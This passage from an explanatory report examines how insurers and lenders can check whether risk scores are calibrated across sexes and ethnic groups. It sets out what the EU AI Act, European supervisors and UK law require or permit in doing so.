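Men cost the insurer $100 more than women who drive the same distance, so at each premium women pay too much and men too little. Women overpay by $48 on average, compared with $80 if the insurer ignored mileage and charged everyone $600. Using mileage, a permitted risk factor, therefore reduces the error but does not remove it. With only these facts, the insurer cannot calibrate its premiums for both sexes without using sex, which the law forbids. More data, such as records of speeding or night driving, could reduce the gap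 further.

The guidelines also leave unclear whether an insurer may charge more for a true risk factor, such as mileage, than it adds to expected claims. In the example, high mileage adds $300 to expected claims for drivers of either sex, but it adds $320 to the premium because high-mileage drivers are more often men. The extra $20 is a proxy effect. Removing it with the formula that Lindholm and colleagues proposed gives premiums of $450 for low-mileage drivers and $750 for high-mileage drivers. Women would then overpay by $50 on average, slightly more than before.

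### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets duties for companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems. Its list includes some of the decisions that depend on calibrated scores:

| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Assessing people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores | Yes, except to detect financial fraud |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance | Yes |
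| Pricing car or home insurance | Not listed |
| Filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, or deciding on promotion and dismissal | Yes |
| Deciding for a public authority who is eligible for essential benefits and services | Yes |

The last entry could cover employment offices that use a score to decide which jobseekers get help. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but not systems that profile people. A credit score would therefore rarely qualify.

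It is less clear whether the Act covers traditional scorecards. In February 2025, the Commission published guidelines that exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression from the definition of AI. If ordinary credit scorecards are also excluded, a lender could avoid the Act's duties by using a simpler model, even though such a model can be worse calibrated for minorities.

#### Data, bias and accuracy

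Article 10 requires developers to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have statistical properties appropriate to the groups on whom the system will be used. Developers must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent or reduce them. Representative data helps with calibration, but it does not correct biased records or supply unrecorded facts.

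Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and developers must state the accuracy measures in the instructions for users. Their technical documentation must also include accuracy for specific groups. This is the closest the Act comes to checking group calibration, but it does not mention calibration, sufficiency or equal error rates. A developer could report only how well a credit score ranks borrowers within each group, which would not reveal that the score overstates one group's risk by five percentage points.

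The Act leaves such details to technical standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting several, including one on managing bias. Developers who follow an officially recognized standard are presumed to comply with the duties it covers. These standards will largely determine whether regulators come to expect group calibration. An international technical report on bias in AI, ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), includes equal error rates and equal selection rates among its measures, but it is not binding.

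Before using the listed credit and insurance systems, banks and insurers must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm. Overpredicting default risk or premiums would be an obvious harm to consider, but the Act does not require the assessment to measure it.

#### Using sensitive data to find bias

EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, which makes it difficult to check calibration across these groups. As adopted in 2024, Article 10 of the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data only if it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not work. Developers must also limit access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have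 corrected the bias. Sex and age are not among these special categories, so developers do not need the exception to check calibration by either.

The exception helps only if the data exist, and a bank that never recorded its customers' ethnicity would have to ask them for it or estimate it. The exception also does not allow a bank to use ethnicity when scoring an applicant. Using a separate calibration curve for each ethnic group would probably be direct discrimination under EU equality law, so a European lender faces much the same limit as an American one. The lender may use group data to find an error and choose a better model, but not to adjust each person's score.

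These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed credit, insurance and employment uses. Delays in writing the technical standards were one of the main reasons.

### European banking and insurance supervisors

EU capital rules already require calibration checks from banks that use their own models to decide how much capital to hold. These banks must sort borrowers into risk grades and regularly compare each grade's predicted default rate with the actual rate. If the actual rate is outside the expected range, the bank has to analyse why. These checks protect the bank from unexpected losses, and they do not have to be done separately for men and women or for ethnic groups. A bank that already records borrowers' sex or ethnicity could check each group separately with little extra work.

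The European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination add a general duty to detect and prevent bias in automated credit models and to monitor the quality of their results. In November 2025, the authority reported finding no significant contradictions between the AI Act and EU banking law and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. Banks therefore have separate instructions on calibration and on bias, but no explicit instruction to combine them.

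In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority published an opinion on insurance AI that the Act does not treat as high-risk, such as car insurance pricing. It covers fairness, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, with stricter expectations where a system could do more harm. In the NAIC minutes, an analyst from the rating agency AM Best described this approach as consistent with the US commissioners' model bulletin. Both documents let insurers decide how to measure fairness.

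### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the ban on sex-based premiums after it left the EU, but it is not bound by the AI Act and has no equivalent law. Its Equality Act allows insurers to use disability if they rely on relevant information from a reliable source and act reasonably. Insurers may also use age if they assess its effect on risk with relevant and reliable information. The Act has no such exception for race. A neutral pricing factor that disadvantages an ethnic group is lawful only if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Evidence that the factor predicts claims accurately would help an insurer show this.

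In 2022, the charity Citizens Advice reported that people of colour paid about £250 a year more for car insurance than White people. It found that differences between areas in crime, traffic accidents and deprivation did not explain the gap. But it did not have insurers' claims data, so it could not tell whether the higher premiums reflected higher claims costs. An insurer could check this by comparing premiums with claims for each ethnic group.

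The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders' and insurers' conduct, relies mostly on general rules. Since January 2022, it has barred home and car insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new customers. That practice had made prices depend on loyalty as well as risk. The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others. A lender could meet that duty partly by checking its scores for each group, but the rules do not prescribe a statistical test.

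The FCA's 2024 literature review on bias in supervised machine learning identified past decisions, historical exclusion and unrepresentative samples as the main sources of bias in data. According to the review, modelling choices can also create bias, and technical corrections need human review and attention to context. The review does not measure how well UK credit scores or premiums are calibrated by group.

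UK data protection law makes it easier than in much of Europe to check whether predictions are calibrated across groups. Organisations can use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, subject to safeguards and provided they do not use it to make decisions about particular people. An insurer can therefore find out whether it overcharges an ethnic group, but it must correct the error using information other than ethnicity.
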